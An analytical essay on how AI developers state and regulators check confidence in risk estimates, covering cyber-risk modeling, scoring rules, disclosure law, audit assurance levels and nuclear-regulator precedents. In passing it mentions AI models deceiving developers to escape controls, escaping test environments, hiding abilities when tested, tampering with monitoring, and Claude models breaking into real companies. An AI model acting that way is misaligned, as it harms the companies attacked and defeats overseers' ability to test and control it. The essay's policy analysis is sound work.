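*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also from SaferAI, is the most detailed published attempt. For each of its nine scenarios, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure.

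The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required about 50 estimates from each expert per round. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range.

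The researchers then checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave estimates far from everyone else's but showed no sign of being less sure. This check can't detect whether the whole group is wrong.

The published error bars cover the middle half of the simulated results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For the experts' ransomware estimates, the average lies above the top of that range. This happens when a few very bad outcomes pull up the average. If nine out of ten equally likely outcomes cost $1 million and the tenth costs $1 billion, the average is about $100 million, but every outcome in the middle half costs $1 million. A reader who read the error bar as the range of likely values would miss most of the expected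 harm.

Simulated experts, this time using Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human estimates, and the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

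The simulated experts' narrow ranges may even have changed the direction of some results. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI. For quantities, the model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6:

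| Invented estimate of damage per attack | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | $1m | $2m | $40m | $8.2m |
| Narrow range | $1m | $2m | $6m | $2.5m |

Both estimators think $2 million is the most likely damage, but the more confident one's average is less than a third of the other's. Overconfidence can therefore make the risk estimate too low, as well as making the interval around it too narrow.

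Even wide intervals leave out much of the structural uncertainty. The model doesn't account for defenders who adopt AI, or for entirely new kinds of attack. It also assumes that attackers can get around a developer's safeguards. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Are rough numbers worse than none?

Many safety specialists are skeptical of numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

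Adding detail to a risk model can make it more misleading. Participants in the SaferAI workshop warned that a complicated model with poor data may give a false sense of accuracy, because its results depend on assumptions that nobody can support. The 2.9% figure calculated above looks like a measurement but came from two guesses, and officials could easily repeat it without mentioning them.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities from experts are unavoidable when someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. A regulator that lets a company release a model has treated the risk as small enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. This is a good argument for estimating the risk, but the evidence would often support nothing more precise than "probably between 1% and 10%".

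*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the more practical argument that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers can both accept that a company would take a dangerous model offline "promptly", but if one puts the chance at 99% and the other at 60%, they can investigate why their estimates differ. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that putting numbers on a safety case can improve it, even though they doubted the totals.

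But this works only if readers can see the steps. A developer that publishes only "95% confidence" gives reviewers nothing to dispute, and the figure may look more scientific than "high confidence" without being better supported. If the developer also publishes the probability for each step and the reasons for it, an outsider could at least replace the least believable probability and see how far the overall figure falls.

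## Can developers be trusted to state their own confidence?

Developers can't be trusted to state their own confidence unless someone else can check what they write. A developer usually gains from a favorable decision about its model, and its choice of words or tests can leave a false impression without any lie. Regulators can score a developer's forecasts, but scoring does very little to stop it from understating rare catastrophes. Outside auditors are a better check, although the audits feasible today still rely heavily on the developer's honesty.

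### How a company's interests distort its statements

If a regulator allows a release only when confidence is "high", a developer with moderate confidence has a reason to overstate it. Developers can overstate their confidence without anyone lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date, and notes that close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts. It also cites Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning about companies that certify their own products under commercial pressure.

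Fear of lawsuits pushes companies to hedge everything. "Our evaluations may not capture all risks" is true of every model, so a developer could print it beside strong or weak evidence, and readers couldn't tell which the developer had. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. It suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows why a company might not want its specific doubts in writing.

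A developer can also avoid learning bad news. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, which would force the developer into a $50 million delay. Skipping the test saves the developer $11 million on average (1 + 0.2 × 50). If releasing the dangerous model would do $200 million of harm to other people, running the test saves them $40 million on average (0.2 × 200). The test is worth running overall, but the developer gains only if it expects to pay for more than about 28% of the harm (11/40).

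A developer that skipped testing could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger. A developer could also run several tests and report only the most reassuring result. If a model has a dangerous ability and each of five independent tests has an even chance of missing it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will miss it.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A heavy fine for overstating confidence encourages vague hedging, and punishing companies for hiding results can discourage them from producing those results at all.

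Companies don't always follow these incentives. In August, for example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating. But a regulator's rules also have to cover developers who would have kept the lower rating.

### Why scoring barely punishes a low number

Forecasters' standard defense against dishonest probabilities is a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they state what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

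If a developer believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, its expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The developer's report has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*). The rest, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when the report is honest and positive otherwise. But for rare events the gap between *q* and *p* is small, and its square is tiny. A developer that believes 5% and reports 1% expects to lose only 0.04², or 0.0016:

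| | Reports 5% | Reports 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if there is no harm (95% likely) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Score if there is harm (5% likely) | 0.9025 | 0.9801 |
| Expected score | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |

Nineteen times out of twenty, the developer gets a better score by understating the risk.

A regulator could charge developers for bad Brier scores, but the charges would have to be impractically large. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 5%, but reporting 1% would get the model released sooner, which is worth $10 million to the developer. To cancel that gain, the regulator would have to charge $6.25 billion per point of Brier score (10 million / 0.0016). A developer that honestly reported 5% would then owe about $5.6 billion if the harm occurred and about $16 million if it didn't. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalties under the Illinois AI law as $1 million for a first violation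 and $3 million for later ones.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is harsher. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who reports 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event occurs. Reporting 1% instead of 5% worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 21%, compared with about 3% for the Brier score. But under any such rule, the lower number still scores better whenever nothing happens, and a company that has caused a catastrophe will face more serious consequences than a bad score.

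### Forecasts worth scoring

Scores are much more useful for events with a probability near 50%. A developer that believes the probability is 50% but reports 10% should expect a Brier score 0.16 worse than if it had reported 50%. That difference is a hundred times the one in the earlier example, although the developer understates the probability by a factor of five in both cases.

Regulators could check stated confidence against many outcomes by asking developers to predict what outside testers will find. Before testing begins, the developer would submit sealed probabilities for questions chosen by the testers, such as whether the testers will get past the model's bioweapon safeguards within 40 hours, or whether the model will solve more than half of a new set of hacking tasks. If a developer gave each of 20 unwelcome findings a 10% chance, about two should turn up. If ten did, the regulator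 would have good reason, within weeks, to think the developer was overconfident.

The testers have to choose the questions because a developer would pick ones it was sure about. They also need good access, since a developer could make its predictions come true by restricting what the testers can try. A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the developer cares mainly about the score. If the regulator also used the predictions to decide whether to allow a release, the developer would have a strong reason to distort them.

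Regulators could score capability forecasts in the same way, but incident counts are harder to use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* limits "critical safety incidents" to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A forecast of zero such incidents will nearly always be right. Even the break-ins by Claude models at real companies might not have counted. A broader definition would produce more data, but developers would still do most of the counting.

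### What happened when companies had to list their risks

Investors have long read companies' descriptions of their own risks. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most public companies to list their main "risk factors" in their annual reports. An obvious danger was that companies would write boilerplate, meaning text that almost any company could use.

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, while becoming more repetitive and less specific. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all the growth.

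The lists still contain useful information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that investors reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and that analysts could assess those companies' risks better.

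Requiring disclosure also seems to have most improved the filings of companies that had been disclosing least. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared filings from before and after the 2005 rule. When disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated their lists more and wrote more readably. After the SEC made disclosure compulsory, the other companies largely caught up. A rule on AI confidence might similarly improve the least forthcoming developers' reports more than Anthropic's, which already contain a good deal of doubt.

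In 2020 the SEC tried to reduce boilerplate by making companies put generic risks at the end of their risk disclosures, under the heading "General Risk Factors". AI regulators could easily copy this by requiring developers to list doubts that apply to every model separately from doubts about the particular model. Readers would then notice if a developer listed no doubts specific to its model.

### Should the law protect candid doubt?

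Before 2005, companies that expected lawsuits wrote better warnings partly because the warnings protected them. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts, that turn out to be wrong. A company can qualify by adding "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important reasons results might differ. It is also protected if the investors suing it can't prove it knew the forecast was false.

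Courts have refused to treat pure boilerplate warnings as meaningful. Companies can also face legal claims for describing a past event as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims that Facebook had misled them by warning that someone could misuse its users' data, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. An AI developer would be making the same mistake if it warned that its models "could" escape a test environment after they had already done so.

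A similar protection for AI could encourage developers to be specific. If a company writes "we have low confidence because we tested the model only in English", future plaintiffs can use that statement against it. Without protection, its lawyers will prefer a vaguer statement such as "our evaluations may have limitations".

The protection could also excuse carelessness. Several appeals courts have let companies qualify for the securities safe harbor in either of two ways, so a company with good enough warnings may be protected even if it knew its forecast was false. An AI developer with the same protection could admit that its tests were poor, release the model anyway and use the admission as a defense when someone got hurt.

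A narrower law could avoid most of this by protecting the statement but not the decision to release the model. Nobody could sue a developer for misleading the public just because an honestly stated confidence level later proved wrong. Victims could still argue that releasing a model on weak evidence was negligent, and could use the developer's statement to show what it knew. The protection should also exclude factual claims, such as "the model failed all 300 attempts", just as the securities safe harbor does not cover statements of present or past fact.

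This version would remove only some of the reasons for vagueness, because developers' candid doubts could still hurt them in a negligence case. It would also add little in California, where SB 53 already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Shielding developers from negligence claims as well would probably make them more candid, but it would take away victims' best evidence. That seems a bad trade, especially since a regulator can get much of the same information from confidential reports.

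### What an audit can establish

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. For "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, they test a company's records and then give an opinion, for example that its accounts present a fair picture. For "limited" assurance, they do less work, mostly questioning managers and looking for odd patterns in the figures, and report only that they noticed nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong.

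A clean report is stronger evidence of safety after a fuller audit than after a limited review. Suppose 10% of developers have a serious flaw in their safety work, a limited review catches 40% of such flaws, a fuller audit catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. A developer with a clean report then has about a 6% chance of a serious flaw after the limited review and about a 1% chance after the audit. Someone who knows only that the developer "passed" can't tell which figure applies.

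*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. They grade how much certainty an audit gives:

| Level | Work involved | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some private information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
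| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that allow for active deception | New ways of cheating; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

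The costs are very uncertain. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledges that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. According to the proposal, AAL-3 was at least very difficult to achieve in January, AAL-4 was infeasible, and neither was likely before 2027 even with heavy investment. So for now, auditors are more likely to catch a developer's honest mistake about its confidence than a deliberate misstatement of it.

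Some contributors to the proposal have a stake in it, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the institute that led the work, has received money from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies. But the proposal openly states what the cheaper audits can't show, which someone trying to sell them would not usually do.

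### What auditors don't get to see

Auditors can be right about the system they examine and still give a misleading picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this, when an audit covers the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. An audit of Anthropic's public product alone could have missed the gap in its bioweapon filters.

Companies also change their systems after an audit. A developer might give a model a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model itself, and an accurate conclusion could become wrong within a month. Under the proposal, each conclusion would therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. A developer's stated confidence level could expire in the same way.

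Under the proposal, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. This would give companies less reason to hide results. It would help less with tests the company never ran, unless auditors could run those tests themselves. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, which could expose cherry-picked results.

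Good access doesn't guarantee good measurements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Who hires the auditor

In Illinois, the developer retains and pays the auditor, according to Latham & Watkins, although the fee can't depend on the results and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Cooley says the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and governance, and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Cooley lists no requirement for the auditor to judge how well the evidence supports a risk estimate.

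The White House arrangement is looser. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the underlying accord, released in September, doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound.

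Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, are the proposal's examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

Frontier AI has very few companies to audit. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one, so it would need other clients to stay under either limit. Independent experts are also scarce, since many specialists own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone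 else on the team to disclose theirs.

States have started to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California laws that create a state registry and working groups on standards, and bar unregistered firms from conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. Registration can exclude unqualified firms, but a developer can still choose the most lenient qualified one.

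Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently rely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. (Government institutes such as AISI also test some models.) If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, an auditor wouldn't lose its next job for writing a harsh report. The clearinghouse could also occasionally give two auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions to see how much a developer's result depends on who examined it.

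## What should a regulator do when confidence is low?

Even an honest, well-audited developer may have to report low confidence, and the regulator must still decide what to do about the model. Low confidence is a good reason to collect more evidence if that evidence could change the decision, and to limit a release whose harms would be irreversible. By itself, it is a poor reason to approve or ban a model. Nuclear regulators, who receive risk estimates from the companies they oversee, already work roughly this way.

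### The case for ignoring confidence

Under standard decision theory, often called Bayesian, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. A regulator that follows this theory has already accounted for its doubts when choosing the probabilities, so a separate confidence level adds nothing to the decision.

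Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's rate of harm is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The average is 1% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%). If each harm costs $1 million, the expected cost per attempt is $10,000, the same as if the regulator were certain the rate was 1%. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, point out that averaging estimates weighted by confidence always gives the same expected cost as certainty about the average. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that climate policy lacks firm probabilities but advises, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

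Broome's advice gives the right answer for a single attempt, but it can fail when people use a model many times. Suppose developers A and B both estimate a 1% rate of harm, A from very little evidence and B from a great deal. The next attempt is equally dangerous with either model, and over 1,000 attempts the expected number of harms is 10 for both. But A has about a 6% chance of 30 or more harms, while B has almost none. If 30 harms would do more than three times the damage of 10, perhaps because they would overwhelm the people who respond to them, A's model has the higher expected harm, and even a strict Bayesian needs to know more than the 1% estimate to see this.

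### When more testing is worth the wait

Confidence also affects whether a regulator should decide now. Suppose releasing a model would bring $200 million in benefits, and each percentage point in its true rate of harm would cost $100 million. The release is worthwhile if the rate is below 2%. If the estimated rate is 1%, releasing either developer's model has an expected net benefit of $100 million.

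If the regulator could learn A's true rate before deciding, it would block the release in the 14% of cases where the rate is above 2%. That knowledge would be worth about $13 million on average. Another 300 trials would provide about $10 million of that, so the regulator should ask A for them if the testing and delay would cost less than $10 million. More trials of B's model would be worth practically nothing, because they almost certainly wouldn't change the decision.

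This argument stays within the standard theory and justifies waiting only when new evidence could change the decision. If the regulator must decide today, the argument gives it no reason to treat A and B differently. Running 300 more trials would also teach the regulator little if the test is unsound.

A regulator has more reason to wait when the possible harm is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if problems appear, so the first weeks of use can serve as a further test. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the evidence has to come before release. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped discover.

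### Higher stakes, better-supported beliefs

Some theorists think confidence should matter even when nobody can collect more evidence. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's conflict. Under the standard theory, a doctor should treat both patients the same way, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

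The example is less decisive than it looks, because a doctor with conflicting results would normally order another test, and the standard theory can recommend that too. If no other test exists and both patients need a decision today, there is much less reason to treat them differently.

Hill's own rule, which first appeared in *Confidence and decision* (2013), is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role in the decision. A person starts with a best estimate and surrounds it with wider and wider ranges, each held with more confidence than the last. The stakes determine which range to use. In one cautious version, the person then judges each option by its worst expected result within that range. With invented ranges and a 2% limit, it would treat A and B like this:

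| Stakes | Range for A | Range for B | Who stays below 2% in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | Both |
| Medium | 0.5–1.8% | 0.9–1.1% | Both |
| High | 0.1–3% | 0.8–1.2% | Only B |

Bradley and colleagues compare boarding a bus without a ticket with building a nuclear plant near a town. Each has a small and poorly known chance of going badly. If every gain and loss from the plant is 100,000 times as large as the matching one from the bus ride, the standard theory gives the same answer in both cases. Under Hill's rule, someone can gamble on the bus ride and still demand better evidence about the plant.

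The rule also gives experts and officials separate jobs. For AI, developers and auditors would report how well supported each range is, and the regulator would decide how much support a release requires. They could express confidence in words such as "medium" and "high", because the rule depends only on the order of the levels. Scholars dispute whether scientific panels could apply this scheme. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not coherently implement a closely related model of confidence, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied to the criticism in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*.

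An older objection is that people who depart from the standard theory can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill answers that they can avoid this by setting different prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black ones and 20 white ones. A cautious person might pay at most $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if the next ball is black, sell the same bet for no less than $800,000, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

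Hill's rule does not specify how much confidence a given level of stakes requires, so a regulator would have to decide. A developer could also avoid a high requirement by splitting one risky release into ten small ones, each with stakes low enough to need little confidence, unless the regulator assessed their combined stakes.

### Two rules for a 2% limit

Suppose a regulator limits the rate of harm to 2%. Under an average rule, a developer passes if its average estimate is below the limit. Under a percentile rule, its 95th percentile must be below the limit, so the developer must be at least 95% sure that it complies. The table adds developer C, which has ample evidence that its rate is about 1.8%.

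| Developer | Average | 95th percentile | Average rule | Percentile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | about 3.0% | Pass | Fail |
| B | 1% | about 1.2% | Pass | Pass |
| A after 300 more trials, none with harm | 0.25% | about 0.75% | Pass | Pass |
| C | 1.8% | about 1.9% | Pass | Pass |

The average rule gives A no reason to keep testing, because A already passes and two harmful results in its next two trials would push its estimate to 2.9%. Under the percentile rule, A benefits from collecting evidence. Fifty trials without a harmful result would bring its 95th percentile just under 2%, and by its own estimate A has about a two-in-three chance of achieving that.

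But a regulator using the percentile rule would also approve C and block A, although C's expected rate of harm is 80% higher than A's. A regulator that relied on this rule alone would accept more expected harm in exchange for certainty.

The percentile rule also ignores how high the true rate could be in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose B admits a 4% chance that its tests are unsound, in which case its true rate would be 50%. B's 95th percentile is still about 1.2%, so it passes the percentile rule, but its average rises to about 3.0%, so it fails the average rule. If B puts the chance of unsound tests at 6%, its 95th percentile jumps to 50%. The outcome under the percentile rule would then depend on the difference between 4% and 6%, which nobody could measure.

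A regulator could require developers to meet both rules. This would catch A's thin evidence as well as B's small chance of a disaster. Someone would still have to check the developers' numbers, since A could pass by claiming more confidence than it has.

The regulator also needs a third result besides pass and fail. Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, describes a 1996 guideline for laboratories that check instruments. If the permitted limit falls inside the 95% uncertainty interval around a measurement, the laboratory does not declare that the instrument complies. The regulator could similarly record that A has "not shown" that it meets the limit, which is more accurate than calling its model unsafe.

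### A famous estimate that was too sure of itself

Nuclear regulators learned about overconfidence from their own study. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate and combine the probabilities of countless chains of part failures. One of the commission's advisers found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared try it yet.

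The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the final study in 1975. Its press release called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks" and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) and could not determine whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. For example, the study had too little data and dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. It also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous. The executive summary, which officials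 and the public read far more than the rest, did not emphasize the uncertainty enough.

A later comparison with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute was more favorable to reactors. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

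The NRC responded by restricting use of the estimate. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the study's method. Staff could compare the importance of different accidents or designs if they took the criticisms into account, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

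This distinction made sense because the study had identified small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances to a reactor's normal operation) as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this enough. Ten weeks after the policy statement, all three contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A similar estimate for AI might be good enough to show which safeguard to fix first, even if it could not support a claim that the risk is "very low".

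### How nuclear and food regulators handle doubt now

Today a US plant owner that wants to change something, such as testing certain valves less often, can support its request with a risk estimate. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, sets rough limits on how much the change may add to the frequency of core damage:

| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|
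| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without calculating the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC compares averages with these limits, but greater uncertainty can still raise an average. Suppose an owner's median estimate of the increase is 0.4 in a million, and its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, the average is 0.5 in a million. If it is ten times the median, the average is about 1.07 in a million, and the owner must also show that the plant's total risk is acceptable.

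The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. One is parameter uncertainty, which concerns inputs such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each input a probability distribution and use these to calculate a distribution for the result. The NRC considers using the average of that distribution an adequate way to handle parameter uncertainty.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the method, such as how to represent human error. An owner must show that reasonable alternative methods would not significantly change the result. The owner should look especially for assumptions that would move the result toward the limit, and either test them or explain why they don't apply.

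Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out, such as the effects of a plant's management on its safety. The NRC accepts that the size of such an omission is difficult or impossible to estimate. The plant's owner can extend the analysis, argue that the missing part doesn't matter for this decision, or accept a stricter limit. Reactors also have several layers of protection, partly to guard against failures that nobody has foreseen.

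The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009) covers in more detail these three types of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). The 2017 revision also explains how to interpret these uncertainties when comparing a result with a limit.

If confidence in the analysis is low, a nuclear plant's owner can apply the change to fewer parts of the plant or introduce it in stages. The owner must also monitor the equipment closely enough to notice problems long before they threaten the public. When a change is near the limits, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also asks about the combined effect of earlier changes. Asking the same of an AI developer would help if it split its release into smaller ones.

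The NRC has big advantages over an AI regulator. It has decades of records on pumps and valves, and most requests it reviews concern small changes to a familiar type of reactor. Its approach may change, however. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's safety advisers, describes a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

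Under the European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis, scientists start with a precise question, such as whether people's exposure to a chemical is below a given level. They then give one probability for the answer that accounts for as many of their doubts as possible, and list the rest separately. If they cannot give any probability, they report that the assessment is inconclusive.

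Under this approach, A would report 86% confidence that its rate is below 2%, and B would report nearly 100%. But if there is a 10% chance that B's tests are unsound, and its true rate would be 10% in that case, B can be only about 90% confident of meeting the limit, not much more than A's 86%. If A's tests have the same weakness, A's confidence falls to about 78%.

This form suits a regulator because it bears directly on the decision the regulator has to make. Officials can require 80% certainty for a minor harm and 99% for a grave one without asking the scientists to redo their work. But a single percentage doesn't show the reasons for doubt, so those must still be stated alongside it.

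### Choosing a response for AI

An AI regulator could respond to low confidence in at least five ways:

| Response | When it helps most | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | The developer has run too few | New tests share the old ones' flaws |
| A wider safety margin | Past errors show roughly how wrong the estimate could be | Nobody knows how wide to make it |
| Limited release | Early use would reveal problems while the developer can still stop them | The first users differ from later ones |
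| An expiry date | Better evidence should arrive soon | Extensions become routine |
| Refusal | The harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, and no lesser limit would contain it | The public loses the benefits, and the developer may still use the model internally |

The regulator's best response depends on why confidence is low. A developer that has run too few tests can run more, but one whose model may have recognized that it was being tested needs a different kind of evidence, such as a study of how people use the model.

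The EU code already requires a safety margin, and a regulator could widen it when evidence is weak. A wider margin works well when the size of the error is known, but past errors are a poor guide to a new model that might have learned to hide its abilities.

A limited release can produce evidence that no laboratory test provides. A developer could first give a model to a few thousand vetted security researchers, then to business customers and then to everyone. But vetted researchers are unlikely to include many criminals, so a first month without incidents shows little about deliberate misuse. Limiting the number of users also does less to contain harm that one person could cause.

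The FDA's experience with accelerated drug approval suggests that a deadline for evidence needs a consequence for missing it. An AI regulator could let permission lapse automatically if the developer hasn't supplied the missing results by then. This rule would be easier to enforce for a model on the developer's servers than for one that people had downloaded.

A regulator has the strongest case for refusing a release when a mistake could kill many people and be irreversible, and a smaller release would be about as dangerous. Even then, the regulator should state what evidence would change its decision. It must also decide whether the refusal covers the developer's own use of the system.

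### An excuse for either side

When confidence is low, people on both sides can claim support for what they already wanted while describing the same evidence correctly. A company can argue that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify an expensive safeguard, and an opponent can argue that the evidence of safety is too weak to justify any release.

The reactor study could support either argument. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the reviewers had no reason to believe Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk of an accident. A supporter of nuclear power could take this to mean that nobody had refuted the low estimate, while an opponent could take it to mean that nobody knew whether reactors were safe.

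A worst-case rule can bias the decision if it counts only the harms of acting, because refusing to release a model then always counts as zero harm. If the model would have found serious flaws in hospital software, refusing also leaves patients exposed, and the regulator has to include that risk. Likewise, a company that opposes a safeguard should have to count the harm that could occur while everyone waits for better evidence.

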